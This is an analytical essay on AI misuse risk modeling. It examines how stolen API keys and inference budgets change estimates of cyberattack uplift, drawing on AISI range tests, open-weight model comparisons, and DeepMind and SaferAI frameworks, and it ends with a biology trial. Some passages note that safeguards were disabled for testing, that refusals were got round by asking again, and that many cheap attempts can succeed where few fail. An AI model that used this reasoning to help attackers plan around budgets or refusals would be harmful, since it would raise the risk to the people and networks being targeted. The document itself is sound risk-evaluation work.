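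The range was easier to attack than a real network. Its computers had automated protection but lacked the latest security updates, and no people or AI systems responded to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models worked alone, and, as Zorz points out, AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker. The results are therefore evidence of what the models can do, but only indirect evidence of uplift.

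### What thieves could afford

We can use the price of a Zero Energy run to compare test budgets with thefts. The table shows how many median GPT-6.2 Astra runs different amounts of stolen use would pay for at list price.

| Amount of stolen use | Zero Energy runs |
|---|---|
| $250, the monthly cap on Google's lowest paid tier | 1 |
| $82,314, the Mexican company's bill for two days | 490 |
| $600,000, the credits a thief took from METR in three weeks | about 3,600 |

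AISI's runs are a realistic length for a thief, since even a stolen key with a tight spending cap would cover one run. But the number of runs is unrealistically low, because a tester makes ten or twelve attempts, while a thief with an uncapped key could make thousands, or attack thousands of different networks.

This matters most for tasks at which a model nearly always fails. Suppose an attack costs $168 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If a tester made 12 attempts, there would be a 99% chance that all of them failed, and the tester might conclude that the model can't do it. A thief with $600,000 of tokens could make about 3,600 attempts and would have a 97% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. To fit that many 15-hour runs into three weeks, the thief would have to keep about 110 going at once, which a rate limit might prevent.

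These figures show only what thieves could do with stolen tokens. A reseller's customers may have used the tokens taken from METR for ordinary programming. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, whereas a stolen key gives access to the public version, which may refuse the work.

A stolen key can also stop working mid-run. The key that Wiz followed worked for about 30 hours of heavy use, long enough for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run but not for GPT-6 Astra's. If keys lasted a day on average and could fail at any moment, 53% would last through the shorter run and 17% through the longer one. A thief with a second key might continue, but the break could give the defender time to notice the attack. Thieves therefore gain more from faster models than paying customers do.

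### Compared with a model anyone can download

Uplift also depends on what the attacker would use instead, which may be an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on one test, The Last Ones, where it fell behind a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at its release.

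GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were much cheaper to run than Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing either. When V4-Pro refused a task, as it sometimes did, AISI asked again.

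To see how this changes uplift, suppose an open-weight model succeeds in 0.05% of attempts at the invented task, a tenth of the best model's rate, but costs $1 per attempt. The attacker has three weeks and can make 20 attempts a day with either model.

| Attacker | With the best model | With the open-weight model | What the best model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays, and has $500 | 10 attempts, 5% | 420 attempts, 19% | nothing |
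| Pays, and has $25,000 | 420 attempts, 88% | 420 attempts, 19% | 69 points |
| Uses a stolen key | 420 attempts, 88% | 420 attempts, 19% | 69 points |

The best model gives no uplift to an attacker with $500, who does better with the cheap one. A stolen key puts that attacker in the same position as someone with $25,000. Compared with an attacker who had no AI and no chance of success, the estimated uplift would be 88 points, but 19 of those would come from the cheap model, which the attacker can use without stealing a key.

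The baseline is also rising. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched the best closed models of June 2026 on three new ranges. Moonshot released the weights in November, so stealing a key to Mythos 5 would now add little for attacks like the ones tested. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range, so for the most difficult work the newest closed models still provide uplift that a downloaded model can't.

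### Uplift as a fall in costs

Google DeepMind's researchers measure uplift by how much cheaper AI makes each stage of an attack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is a "cost collapse" in stages that used to require months of expert work. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack to study, identified the stages that cost attackers the most, and tested a model on tasks from those stages. They aim to give each model a "cost differential score", which would rise with the amount the model cuts from an attacker's costs.

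To find the expensive stages, ten Google hacking experts estimated how much work it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days to dollars at $500,000 a year. They call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of the total resources. The average for each stage covers only the attacks in which that stage was a bottleneck.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average cost |
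|---|---|---|
| Building the malware or exploit | 9 | $206,700 |
| Researching the target | 7 | $44,800 |
| Achieving the goal once inside | 5 | $525,000 ($16,500 without one outlier) |
| Exploiting the weakness | 4 | $19,300 |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | $15,800 |
| Controlling the infected computers | 3 | $17,300 |
| Installing the malware | 2 | $8,300 |

If uplift is measured as a percentage reduction in cost, it hardly matters who pays for the tokens. If a model could do $206,700 worth of exploit-building for $2,000, the attacker would save 99% of the cost, and stealing the tokens would save the last 1%. That last 1% matters more to someone who could never have raised the $2,000, but the percentage doesn't measure how many such people there are.

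Rodriguez and colleagues suggest four measures of cost: the time a task takes, the success rate, the skill the attacker needs, and how easily the attacker can repeat the task on other targets. They don't list the price of inference. In their own test, Gemini 2.0 Flash could run only 30 commands per challenge, and it solved 11 of 50 challenges. A higher limit might not have helped that model much, because models of early 2025 tended to get stuck, but the same limit today could hide most of what a leading model can do.

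### Uplift as expected harm

The research organisation SaferAI estimates the harm to victims in dollars instead of the cost to attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

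Murray and colleagues estimated all four twice, once for attackers who get no useful help from AI and once for attackers with the best AI of late 2025. In seven of the nine models, AI raised the expected harm. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one model, about ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

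Budget hardly appears in these estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They rate its ability by the hardest benchmark task it can complete in a single try, so a model that succeeds once in 400 tries would probably get no credit for that task. A larger budget could still raise the number of attempts, but a rise in attempts was not the main reason for the change in harm in any of the nine models. The simulated experts attributed this to the risk of arrest and the lack of other infrastructure. Their explanation fits what fraudsters spend on domains and accounts, but it came from a language model, so it is weak evidence about criminals.

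*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that SaferAI's general method emphasizes cost less than DeepMind's does. The two methods could be combined, since a lower cost per attempt should affect how many people attack and how often. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that uplift comes from new abilities in some of SaferAI's scenarios and from greater volume or lower barriers to entry in others. Free tokens should make the most difference where uplift comes from volume.

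### Thresholds without a budget

AI companies' safety frameworks typically take an if-then form, according to Murray and colleagues. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company adds certain protections. Such a rule doesn't require the company to specify how much an attacker can spend, but whether a model reaches the threshold can depend on that amount. If the threshold were a 20% success rate, the model in AISI's illustration would stay below it at 2 million tokens per attempt and cross it at 50 million.

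AISI asks testers to report their limits on tokens, steps, money and time, and says that only some do so. A threshold could include these limits. For example, a company could add protections if a model succeeds at least half the time within $10,000 of tokens, or within three weeks of unlimited use. The dollar limit would apply to attackers who pay for their own use, and the time limit to those who don't. Both figures are arbitrary, but if a company published its own, outsiders could compare them with actual thefts.

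### Biology, where free tokens would change little

Free inference removes c_model, the inference cost of an attempt, but leaves the other costs, c_other. An attacker with a fixed budget can then make more attempts by a factor of

1 + c_model ÷ c_other

If an attempt costs $50 in inference and $1 in everything else, free inference allows 51 times as many attempts on the same budget. The increase is less than 1% if an attempt costs $4 in inference and $500 in materials and labour.

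Laboratory biology is much closer to the $500 case. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

The price of tokens would not have been a serious obstacle for these novices. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, someone who asks a model 100 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would pay $3.60 a day, so a stolen key would save them little. They more likely lacked practical skill, which they couldn't get by using more tokens.

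The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better practical help. The trial may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. If the two groups were equal in size, and 50% of novices would have completed a task without AI and 60% with it, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. The result also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from a model's advice. But even if a newer model did help, it would probably be because its answers were better, rather than cheaper or more numerous.

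Some estimates of biological risk reflect this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work that estimates how much more likely an epidemic would become if the share of science students who could make a dangerous virus rose by 10 percentage points. The estimate does not use the number of tokens as an input.

### Free access for everyone, or only for some?

The cautious approach is to assume that every attacker has unlimited free access to the best model. Thieves have obtained hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, and no tester can predict who will do so next. Also, if one thief uses stolen tokens to build an exploit and sells it, thousands of attackers who never had access to the model can use that exploit.

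Testing with a generous budget also helps forecast what attackers will be able to do later with less money. By Epoch AI's rough estimate of how fast prices fall, an attack that costs $50,000 in tokens today will cost $5,000 to $10,000 in a year, so the results of a test on a small budget may be out of date before anyone acts on them.

But most attackers probably don't have such access. In the invented example, an attacker succeeds 88% of the time with stolen access to the best model and 19% of the time with the open-weight one. If 5% of attackers have stolen access, the average success rate is 22%. Assuming that everyone has free access to the best model produces an estimate of 88%, which is four times the average. An overestimate like this could lead a company to withhold a useful model, or a hospital to spend its security budget on the wrong threat.

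Assuming free access also makes some defences look useless. If a risk model sets the chance of free access at 100%, spending caps, faster detection of stolen keys and bans on resellers can't lower its estimate, because they all work by reducing the number of attackers with access or the time they have it. Murray and colleagues propose a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but leave it out because attackers can still get around most safeguards. They are thinking of refusals, but the same factor could also cover whether attackers can afford access.

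It is hard to estimate what share of attackers have stolen access. Reports of theft and resale show only that such access is common enough to support a market. It may also be better to weight the average by attacks than by attackers. If the 5% with stolen access each launch ten times as many attacks as everyone else, they account for about a third of all attacks, and the average success rate rises to 43%. Attackers with the most valuable targets also have the most reason to look for stolen access.

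The better assumption depends on the decision. A company deciding whether a model can do something catastrophic should test it as if the attacker had free access, because one person with a stolen key could be enough to cause the harm. An insurer estimating next year's losses from ordinary fraud should weight the uplift by how many attackers have that access, because those losses depend on what thousands of attackers can do. Both estimates should use the best open-weight model as the baseline, or they will count harm that would happen even if nobody stole a key.
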